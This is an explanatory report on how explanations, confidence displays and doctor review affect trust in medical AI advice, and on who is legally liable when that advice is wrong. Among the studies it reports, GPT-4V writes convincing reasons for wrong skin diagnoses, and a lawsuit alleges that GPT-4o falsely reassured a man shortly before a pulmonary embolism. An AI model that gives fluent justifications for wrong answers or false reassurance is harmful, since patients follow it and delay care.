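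Explanations seem to raise people's confidence more reliably than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation that followed made them more confident but no more accurate, and its effect didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

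### Symptom checkers that aim to be trusted

Two earlier experiments tested what makes laypeople trust a symptom checker. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar inflammation of the arteries in the head. One group got no explanation. The other three were told which answers had influenced the diagnosis, shown an appeal to social proof (evidence from other people), or given a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the facts would have to differ for the chatbot to reach a different diagnosis.

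The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine and only a marginal difference for temporal arteritis. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease, which would mean that explanations most influence the people least able to check them.

The researchers used trust as their measure of a good explanation, so the experiment did not test whether the trust was deserved. They say the goal of a symptom checker's explanation is to generate enough trust for the patient to follow the triage advice, whereas the patient wants to know what is causing her symptoms. A maker who aims for that trust could count an explanation as a success even if it persuaded people to follow bad advice.

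In *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) studied whether a symptom checker's appearance affects trust in it. They asked 494 Americans whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed professional care or could look after himself. A mock symptom checker then contradicted each participant's answer. The screen showed a picture of a doctor, an icon representing AI or a plain company logo.

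The pictures made no detectable difference to trust, but 77.7% of participants changed their answer to match the app. Of the 34 who had been completely certain, 19 changed their answer. The case was athlete's foot, for which either answer was reasonably safe, so people may have seen little reason to reject the advice. Still, the app gave opposite advice to different people about the same foot, and most of them followed it. Makers probably wouldn't make users much more cautious by removing the picture of the doctor.

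### Why a persuasive explanation may carry no information

Written explanations can make people rely more on advice without helping them judge it, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one program classified the photograph and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for that classification. When the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. GPT-4V's explanations rarely invented clinical signs, but they often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present.

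Bayes' rule shows why such an explanation shouldn't change anybody's mind:

odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before × (share of right advice with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong advice with one)

Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, the ratio of those two rates is 1, and the odds are still 4 to 1 after reading the explanation. A reader who becomes more confident in an answer because its explanation is convincing has made a mistake.

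Suppose the tool instead offers a claim the user can check, and the claim holds up for 90% of right answers but only 45% of wrong ones. If it holds up, the odds that the answer is right double to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 42%, and the user has a good reason to look further.

The woman with the swollen calf might read that she probably has a muscle strain because her calf is sore and hurts when she walks. Those symptoms are real, but she would be just as likely to have them with a clot. The explanation would be useful only if it mentioned something that distinguishes a strain from a clot, such as whether she had injured the leg.

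A fluent explanation makes this harder to notice. Xu and colleagues suggest that a well-written explanation gives people an illusion of understanding, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change how they see an ambiguous photograph. Heat maps take some effort to interpret, and similar photographs encourage comparison, so both require more work from the viewer. But with these displays, as with written explanations, laypeople followed wrong advice more often than when they saw confidence alone, so a less fluent explanation is at best a partial remedy.

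### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence figure avoids the problem of persuasive prose, but people have to be able to use it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with written answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer. They saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms or not at all.

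| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The difference in the last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and none of the displays improved it noticeably. Marking each uncertain word made people accept about six points more of right and wrong answers alike, much as the written explanations did in the skin experiment. The smaller difference for a single figure may be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between groups.

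The experiment is better evidence against adding a confidence percentage without checking whether it is informative than against confidence figures in general. GPT-4o mini was a small model even when it was new, and the researchers deliberately didn't select questions on which its uncertainty was informative. If a model gives equally high confidence figures for its right and wrong answers, as AMIE did in Boston, no way of displaying them can help people tell the answers apart.

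*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a study of breast cancer diagnosis. Participants agreed less with the AI and took longer when its confidence was low, but their performance did not change significantly. High confidence slightly lowered their performance, perhaps because they relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also lead people to reject good advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a trial in which pharmacists checked whether medicines had the right contents. Those who could see the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject a correct medicine that the AI had advised accepting. Those who saw only its verdict sometimes relied on it too much. Wrongly rejecting a medicine wastes some time, but a patient who rejects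 correct advice to go to hospital may face worse consequences.

The wording of doubt matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Makers could easily adopt the first phrase, but the model would also have to use it when its answer is uncertain, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are.

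### Making people judge for themselves

A maker can ask users to think about whether to trust the tool, without changing what it displays. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this calibration step with 20 doctors in Japan. Each doctor had up to three minutes per case to read a patient's history and a list of ten possible diagnoses, both from the AI system AI Monshin, and then give up to three diagnoses. Half the doctors also read the sentence "Please consider whether the correct diagnosis is included in AI's list" and answered yes or no.

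The doctors who were asked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others. The list contained the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. The doctors said it was there in 87% of judgements when it was, and in 64% when it was not. They were closer to User C in the earlier example, who followed right and wrong suggestions equally often, than to User B.

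With ten doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But there is also reason to expect no benefit, because in this step doctors had to judge the list without any new information, such as the system's past accuracy on similar cases. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they provided no material or warning to help doctors recognise when they were trusting the list too much.

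A stronger version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues assigned participants to one order or the other, and the order made no difference to final accuracy among laypeople or doctors. However, the share of doctors who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw written explanations first, which is a reason to worry about showing explanations early. Doctors in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were also easier to mislead when the AI's suggestions came early and with little help in interpreting them, though they rarely gave up a correct diagnosis.

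*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of judgment and advice matters, using an AI that gradually failed. The 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer.

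With the AI's advice, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice did not prevent this. In the last block, participants who did so scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided answers had not become worse, so they were giving up better answers after seeing the advice. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses also fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they tended to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

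An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, and heart sounds are hard to interpret, but the result fits with the athlete's foot experiment and with the dermatology doctors who abandoned correct answers when the assistant disagreed. Making a judgement before seeing the advice may also have a drawback. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, people who had already judged a pair of faces were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. When they correctly changed their minds, they were no more confident than when they made mistakes.

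Even a user who knows that she disagrees with the AI needs some further evidence to decide who is right.

### What could help a user decide

Patients can check facts about themselves much better than they can check medical claims. The woman with the swollen calf can correct a line that reads "You have not travelled recently", though she can't judge a claim about the risk of clots. Showing patients such facts is a good use of an explanation, because missing or mistaken facts caused many of the failures when laypeople used chatbots. Doctors can also check the medical reasoning, so they should get the findings for and against each condition and a link to the guideline.

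People need more than access to sources to judge advice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, broken links alerted some participants to the AI's mistakes, but one participant who reported checking carefully on the web got only half of the questions right. Users need evidence that they can understand and that can show when a suggestion is wrong.

The tool could also give the best reason against its suggestion. Under "muscle strain", it could add "You don't remember injuring your leg, and you took a long flight four days ago." This would give the woman information that a fluent case for a strain would leave out. The idea is sensible, but Villavicencio and colleagues' step-by-step display included arguments for and against the answer, and people judged the answers no better with it. They also searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% without the display, perhaps because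 the answers seemed to have been checked already. The same model produced the answers and the arguments, so both may have had the same gaps.

A tool could also signal that a case is unusual. Xu and colleagues noticed that their AI did better than people when a disease was hard to see, but did poorly with atypical or unexpected features, where people sometimes did better. With a warning on those cases, a doctor would know when her own judgement is most valuable. The most encouraging evidence for such a signal is the earlier trial of traffic-light ratings, though its doctors also saw the tool's benchmark accuracy. Other models produced the ratings, so the light could be red even when the assistant's answer sounded confident.

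Xu thinks a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. That warning is much more useful to a patient if it comes with advice on where to seek care.

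## Whether a doctor's involvement makes patients' trust more accurate

A patient who can't judge an assistant's advice herself may reasonably look for a sign that a doctor endorses it. That sign could make her trust all the advice more, or trust the right advice more and the wrong advice less. There is good evidence that a doctor's involvement raises trust, but very little on whether it makes trust more accurate.

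A doctor can make patients' trust more accurate by correcting the AI's advice, so that patients who believe it are right more often, or by telling them which parts to doubt. If she does neither and her name only reassures patients, they may trust the advice more than it deserves.

### How much a doctor adds

For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults in December 2024 to imagine a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would suggest a diagnosis. The visits varied at random in six features. Each person chose the better visit in each of six pairs and rated their trust in both diagnoses.

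| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
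| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

The paper and the University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, both say people were "18.4%" more likely to choose a visit with a clinician. The figure is actually a difference in percentage points. People chose one visit from each pair, so the average chance of a visit being chosen was 50%. Including a clinician raised it from about 41% to 59%, a relative increase of about 45%.

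The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. People trusted a more accurate AI more, as calibrated trust requires, at least for the tool as a whole. But they were shown the AI's accuracy, which patients rarely see. They also responded less to unfavorable information than to favorable information. They trusted an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men no less than one with no information about its data, perhaps because they already assumed the worst when they had no details.

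A clinician's presence mattered about as much to these respondents as an improvement in the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. Whether it should have mattered that much depends on what she did, and the description gave no detail about her role beyond her presence during the visit. She might have checked the diagnosis or only shown the patient to the booth.

Bracic and colleagues also averaged the effect of each feature over all the others, so their results can't show whether people valued the clinician more when the AI was poor, which is when a competent check would be most useful. If people valued her equally whether the AI was excellent or bad, they were responding to her presence rather than to how much she could help. One of the researchers, the law professor Nicholson Price, warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill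 to oversee AI in individual visits.

Opinion polling shows a similar preference for human involvement. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 3% were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. Another 47% were open to it if a human did a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all. But Pew asked about "a human" rather than a doctor and didn't define "review", so the answer could cover both a nurse who skims a summary and a doctor who examines the patient.

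In the same survey, 31% were not sure whether AI would make diagnoses more or less accurate. Wanting a safeguard is sensible when you don't know how often a tool is wrong, but it doesn't show that the safeguard works.

### When a doctor uses AI

People can trust a doctor's advice less when they are told that AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 participants scenarios of patients receiving medical advice. Everyone read the same information, but the researchers attributed it to a human doctor, an AI, or a human working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was attributed to AI, with or without a human.

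The wording was identical, so the label caused the whole difference. Someone who can't assess medical advice may reasonably use its source as a clue, but this helps only if the sources differ in reliability.

A clinic that adds a doctor to its chatbot could end up offering the same service as a clinic that adds a chatbot to its doctors. Patients of the first might be reassured and patients of the second worried, because each group compares the service with a different starting point. At least one of those reactions must be a poor guide to how good the service is.

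Patients don't always trust doctors less for using AI. Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, surveyed 398 current and former patients of a hospital in Utrecht. Some read about a premature baby with a possible blood infection, and others about an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended treatment either with or without help from AI. Overall, using AI made no significant difference to patients' trust in the doctor. But among those who read about the baby, women rated the doctor who used AI lower for competence (a median of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 6.0) and integrity (5.8 compared with 6.5).

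That result may be partly due to chance, because it comes from only 94 women and sex was one of five characteristics the researchers examined. The answers also date from April 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and concern treatment rather than diagnosis.

Patients' trust may depend more on how the doctor uses AI than on whether she uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments in which Germans imagined four visits to an eye clinic. In the first, with 489 participants, the doctor worked alone, used an AI that highlighted features in an image of the eye, or used one that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

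The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor formed her own opinion before looking at the AI's output.

| What the AI did | Doctor looked at everything together | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Trust without AI was 5.17. Compared with that, an AI's suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it before reaching a diagnosis herself. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and several wanted her to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

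These participants, whose average age was about 25, had identified a real danger. They gave about half a point more trust when the doctor judged first, but the trials described earlier don't show that this reliably protects doctors from wrong advice. Schaffernak never told participants whether the AI was right or whether the doctor agreed with it, so the experiments can't show whether their trust was accurate.

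Willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than trust did, and in the first experiment the differences in willingness were not significant. Every visit ended with a worrying result that needed action, so people may have thought it safer to accept treatment whatever they felt about the AI. A reassuring result would be a more important test for symptom-based tools, because if the woman with the swollen calf wrongly trusts the advice to rest at home, nobody will look for a clot.

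### Whether trust rises only when it should

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Some labels said that the patient's own health care provider had verified the results. Patients who saw this line had 1.47 times the odds of giving a higher rating for their intention to use the watch, and their odds of giving a higher rating for needing a second opinion were a quarter lower.

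Both changes make sense if a provider really has checked the result. But participants in the experiment received no results, so it doesn't show what happens when a provider has approved a wrong one. The same statement would presumably also make a patient with a wrong result, who most needs a second opinion, less inclined to seek one.

No study appears to have measured how often patients follow right and wrong advice with and without a supervising doctor. Patients' attitude scores rose after their chats with AMIE, but every chat was supervised, so the rise can't show what difference supervision makes.

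Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give people a mix of right and wrong advice, tell half the people that a doctor had reviewed it, and record what each person decided. The table shows two invented results.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor mentioned | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Doctor mentioned, trust only greater | 85% | 65% | 20 |
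| Doctor mentioned, trust more accurate | 85% | 35% | 50 |

A survey that asked only about trust in right advice would find the same benefit in the last two rows.

In a study of doctors' involvement, researchers would have to give patients the same AI advice with and without a doctor. Otherwise they could not separate the doctor's effect on patients' judgement from her effect on the advice. A second stage could let the doctor edit the advice. She might help mainly by removing wrong advice, which could make patients safer even if they were no better at spotting mistakes.

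When the advice is identical, a standing statement that a doctor has reviewed it is no more likely than a standing disclaimer to produce the result in the last row. In practice, the doctor's approval becomes informative if she withholds it much more often from wrong advice than from right advice, but the patient can't see how often she withholds it from either.

### When the AI and the doctor agree

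Many patients consult a chatbot first and then compare its answer with their doctor's. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms, two-thirds of them aged 25 or under. They then surveyed 546 adults who had recently used AI this way and had also seen a health professional.

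Patients often treated agreement between the AI and their doctor as independent confirmation. One patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave recent eating habits as a more likely cause, and the patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. In the survey, people who reported more such agreement also trusted doctors more, as did people who felt that AI had helped them understand their doctor's reasoning.

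These are only correlations. The same people answered all the questions at one time, and the analysis did not adjust for age, health or education, so a generally positive outlook could account for some of the pattern. Ding and Wang also use the term "calibrated illness appraisal" for respondents' own ratings of, for example, whether AI had helped them judge the severity of their symptoms and stay calm, but they did not compare those judgements with respondents' actual conditions.

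How much a patient should be reassured when the doctor and the assistant agree depends on how the doctor reached her opinion. Suppose the only question is whether the woman with the swollen calf needs a scan. The assistant gets such questions right in 80 of 100 cases, and so does the doctor when she works alone.

| How the doctor forms her opinion | They agree and are right | They agree and are wrong | Chance that they are right when they agree |
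|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the AI's answer, and her errors are unrelated to its errors | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Without seeing the AI's answer, but both find the same cases hard | 68 | 8 | 89% |
| After seeing the AI's answer, which she adopts half the time | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| After seeing the AI's answer, which she always adopts | 80 | 20 | 80% |

In the first row, the doctor is right in 64 (80%) of the 80 cases the assistant gets right, and wrong in four (20%) of the 20 it gets wrong. The second row assumes that she is wrong in 40% of the cases the assistant gets wrong but only 15% of those it gets right, which keeps her overall accuracy at 80%. This row is more realistic, because dermatology doctors in the earlier trial also tended to struggle with the questions their assistant got wrong.

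In the third row, the doctor adopts the AI's answer in a random half of cases and judges the other half alone. She agrees with the AI 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Her agreement therefore raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 6:1, whereas agreement from a fully independent doctor would raise them to 16:1. In the last row, her agreement doesn't change the odds.

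In every row, the patient hears that her doctor agrees with the AI, but she would hear this more often from a doctor who copies the AI's answers. A fully independent doctor disagrees with the AI in 32 of 100 cases, one who adopts half its answers in 16, and one who adopts them all in none. So as doctors copy the AI more, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that it is right, while patients hear that agreement more often and get fewer warnings that something may be wrong.

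When there are many possible diagnoses instead of two, a doctor and an AI assistant working independently would seldom make the same mistake by chance, so their agreement would be stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right. But a doctor who has read the AI's answer can still repeat its mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

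Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their use of AI from their doctors, often because they feared seeming distrustful. This may have made a doctor's agreement with the AI more meaningful, since she hadn't seen its answer. But the answer can still influence the doctor through what the patient tells her. If a chatbot has suggested a muscle strain, the woman may describe a sore muscle and leave out the flight.

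Hiding the chatbot's answer also stops the doctor from correcting it. The interviewees who mentioned AI to their doctors generally said the doctors had responded well. A patient could get most of both benefits by describing her symptoms in full, listening to the doctor's opinion, and only then mentioning what the chatbot suggested. If the chatbot warned of an emergency, she should tell the doctor at once.

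Asking the AI after seeing the doctor is less useful than asking it before. Some patients went back to it to understand what the doctor had told them. This can help with medical terms, but it isn't a second opinion if the chatbot already knows the doctor's diagnosis.

When a doctor and an AI disagree, patients also need care in deciding whom to trust. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a radiating pain that the AI suggested could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the patient trusted the first doctor less. But the first doctor may have been right to check for a more dangerous cause, and the AI's better guess didn't prove that the doctor had been careless.

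### What a notice of review should include

Patients can consider how a doctor reached her opinion only if someone tells them. In a separate Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for health care providers to tell them when they use AI in their care, and 81% wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis. But 46% weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. California's disclosure exemption for messages reviewed by a licensed professional leaves some of these patients uninformed.

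"Reviewed by a doctor" is too vague to help them much. A useful notice would answer several questions:

- Who reviewed the advice, and is that person treating the patient?
- Did the reviewer read the whole conversation or only a summary, and did she see the AI's suggestion before forming her own opinion?
- Did she examine the patient or speak to her?
- Could she change the advice, ask more questions or call the patient in, and did she do any of these?

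The first question matters because the reviewer may not be the treating doctor, and at the Boston clinic some treating doctors had not seen AMIE's material. The second affects how much the doctor's agreement should count. The third is essential for anyone with a swollen calf, because reading a transcript can't replace an examination.

Suppose the assistant suggested a muscle strain and rest, and a doctor then read the conversation. A misleading notice might be:

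> Our medical team has reviewed this advice, so you can follow it with confidence.

Every word before the comma could be true if a nurse had glanced at a summary. The rest encourages the patient to trust the advice without giving her a reason. An accurate notice might be:

> Please come to the clinic today so we can examine your leg. An AI program interviewed you and suggested a strained muscle. Dr Lewis, a family doctor who has not treated you before, read the full interview and the program's suggestion together. She has not spoken to you or examined you. The program advised rest at home, but Dr Lewis changed this because you recently took a long flight and could have a blood clot. If you become breathless or have chest pain, call an ambulance.

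The sentence about what Dr Lewis changed is the most valuable because it is specific to this patient's advice. If she had agreed with the program, the notice could add that she saw its suggestion first, so her approval is not an independent second opinion. If she had recorded her own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion and the two matched, the clinic could report that too.

Patients may also want to know about the software. Participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* asked about its accuracy, and some also wanted to know what its errors could mean for them. When a doctor reviews the software's advice, the most relevant figure is how often the final message is right, and a clinic can't work that out from the software's accuracy alone.

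All this information makes the notice longer. Schaffernak's second experiment excluded 189 of the 850 people who began it because they could not correctly report what the AI had done or when the doctor had looked at it, although they had just read four descriptions. A worried patient reading on a phone may take in even less. The notice should therefore begin with what the patient should do, and the clinic could put the software's test results on a separate page.

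An honest notice may also make some people reject good advice, given how participants reacted to AI in Reis and colleagues' experiments. This is a real risk when the advice is to come in today. But not mentioning the AI would deny patients information that most of them want, and a vague assurance would encourage them to trust wrong advice too. A stated reason, such as the flight, gives the patient a fact she can check and a better basis for following the advice than the doctor's title alone.

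Clinics can test which wording works. According to epocrates, Duong and colleagues call for research on how to explain AI safeguards to patients, and for tests during actual care, in an August 2026 study of consumers' views. A clinic could begin with invented cases, show each notice with both right and wrong advice, and keep the version that leads people to follow right advice more often than wrong advice by the widest margin.

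## Who is legally answerable when misplaced trust causes harm

Some patients will follow wrong advice and be harmed, however carefully a clinic words its notices. Whether anyone has to compensate them depends on who used the assistant, what that person did with its advice, and whether a court treats the software as a product. Courts have barely begun to settle whether chatbots are products.

### One missed clot, three arrangements

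Suppose the woman with the swollen calf tells the assistant about her flight, but it suggests a strained muscle and advises rest. Four days later, part of a clot breaks off and blocks an artery in her lungs (a pulmonary embolism). She survives with lasting damage and sues.

A claim against a doctor is normally for professional negligence. The woman must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused her injury by doing so. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and other doctors usually testify about it. A wrong diagnosis isn't negligent in itself, because competent doctors sometimes miss clots.

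A patient usually has to show that the doctor's carelessness more likely than not caused her harm. If prompt treatment would have prevented an embolism in 70 of 100 similar patients, she passes this test. If the figure is 40, she traditionally gets nothing, however careless the doctor was, although some American states compensate patients for the lost chance.

The patient can also sue the maker for negligence, but she may prefer strict product liability because she would have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, not that the maker was careless. The defect can be in the design or the warnings. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

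The table shows the main things she would have to prove in each arrangement, in simplified form.

| | Against the doctor | Against the hospital | Against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| She used a chatbot alone | No claim, as no doctor treated her | No claim | The chatbot was defective or the maker careless, and this caused the harm |
| A doctor followed the assistant | A competent doctor would have ordered a scan anyway | It answers for the doctor's negligence, or was careless in choosing the tool or training staff | The same, and the doctor's decision does not relieve the maker of liability |
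| A doctor approved the message without reading the transcript | A competent doctor would have read it and acted on the flight | It answers for the doctor's negligence, or gave her too little time to read | The same, and the maker could foresee approval without reading |

In the first arrangement, the patient's compensation depends on her claim against the maker, which may argue that she ignored its warnings. In many places, a court can reduce the amount if she was partly at fault.

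In the second, the doctor can't defend herself just by pointing to the software, because she was supposed to use her own judgement. But if competent colleagues routinely rely on such a tool, her lawyers can argue that relying on it met the standard of care. The hospital is normally liable for an employee's negligence, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. In that case, the woman may need to show that the hospital itself was careless.

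The third gives her the strongest case against the doctor, especially if the software's log shows that the doctor approved the message after 15 seconds. She must still prove that reading the transcript would have made a difference. It would have here, because the transcript mentioned the flight, but it might not have if the assistant had never asked about travel.

A doctor who read the whole transcript and overlooked the flight would be harder to sue. Experiments have found that careful reviewers miss many errors, so her lawyers could argue that a competent doctor might have missed this one. The patient might then be unable to prove that the doctor was negligent, even though the failure was predictable. The same evidence would help the patient sue the hospital, which chose a safeguard it had reason to know was weak.

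### Whether a warning to the doctor is enough

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices in the United States have a defence called the learned intermediary doctrine. A maker generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, even if it doesn't warn the patient directly. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, understands the risks and decides whether to use the product.

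This suits the second arrangement fairly well. If the maker told doctors that its assistant often misses clots in people who have recently travelled, a doctor could act on that. A general statement that AI makes mistakes would give the maker a weaker defence. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't necessarily defeat a claim that the maker should have designed the interview better.

The learned intermediary defence suits the third arrangement less well. A maker that sells a tool because it saves doctors time has some reason to expect that doctors will read quickly. It is uncertain whether this would defeat the defence, but a court could reasonably ask whether the maker's own product weakened the independent judgment that the defence expects of doctors.

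In the first arrangement, there is no doctor to warn. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a drug maker could not rely fully on the learned intermediary doctrine if it advertised directly to patients. A company that offers health advice to the public without a doctor has an even weaker claim to its protection.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product. This includes AI systems, as well as software that a company supplies free of charge as part of its business. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially changes a product can count as placing it on the market again.

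Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the woman might have to rely on older national rules. The country's courts would still have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

She would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm. And she may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

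Under two other provisions, a maker can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for her injury, and it can't reduce what it owes her because a doctor also failed. So in the third arrangement, the maker couldn't lower her compensation by arguing that the doctor should have read the transcript. The maker could still try to recover some of the money from the doctor or clinic, and a court could reduce the award if the woman herself was at fault.

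In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a health column's wrong advice, to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive may leave a gap, because its preamble still excludes mere information. A chatbot's maker could argue that "you have strained a muscle" is information, and the woman could reply that the defect is in the software that generated it. Her reply seems stronger, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, questions the reader and tailors its advice to the answers. No court has yet ruled on this.

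The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own services, so claims against her still fall under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three American lawsuits

Three recent lawsuits against OpenAI show how claimants are trying to apply American law to chatbots. Their claims are allegations, and only the first lawsuit is mainly about diagnosis.

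Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, brought the case most like the invented one. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), dated 21 July, that GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. He says GPT-4o told him to keep resting in a recliner and to treat his condition as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. By his account, he had a massive pulmonary embolism on 13 July 2025, hours after GPT-4o reassured him about tenderness in his groin.

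Winters therefore has two arguments about causation. One is that false reassurance delayed his treatment, as in the invented case. The other is that the advice helped cause the clots, since he alleges that his doctors blamed them on his immobility. He would need medical evidence for both, and OpenAI could point to his earlier illnesses as another explanation for his symptoms.

His legal claims include defective design, negligence and failure to warn. He argues that the label "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info" was inadequate, and that the chatbot added fewer disclaimers as their conversations grew longer. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of breaking California's law against AI systems that pose as licensed professionals. That law took effect almost six months after his embolism, which is a problem for that accusation.

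In CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He said that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps was misguided and could keep people from useful tools. Under OpenAI's terms, users rely on its output at their "sole risk". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that disclaimers can work but that "at some point they give out", when the chatbot's own statements contradict them.

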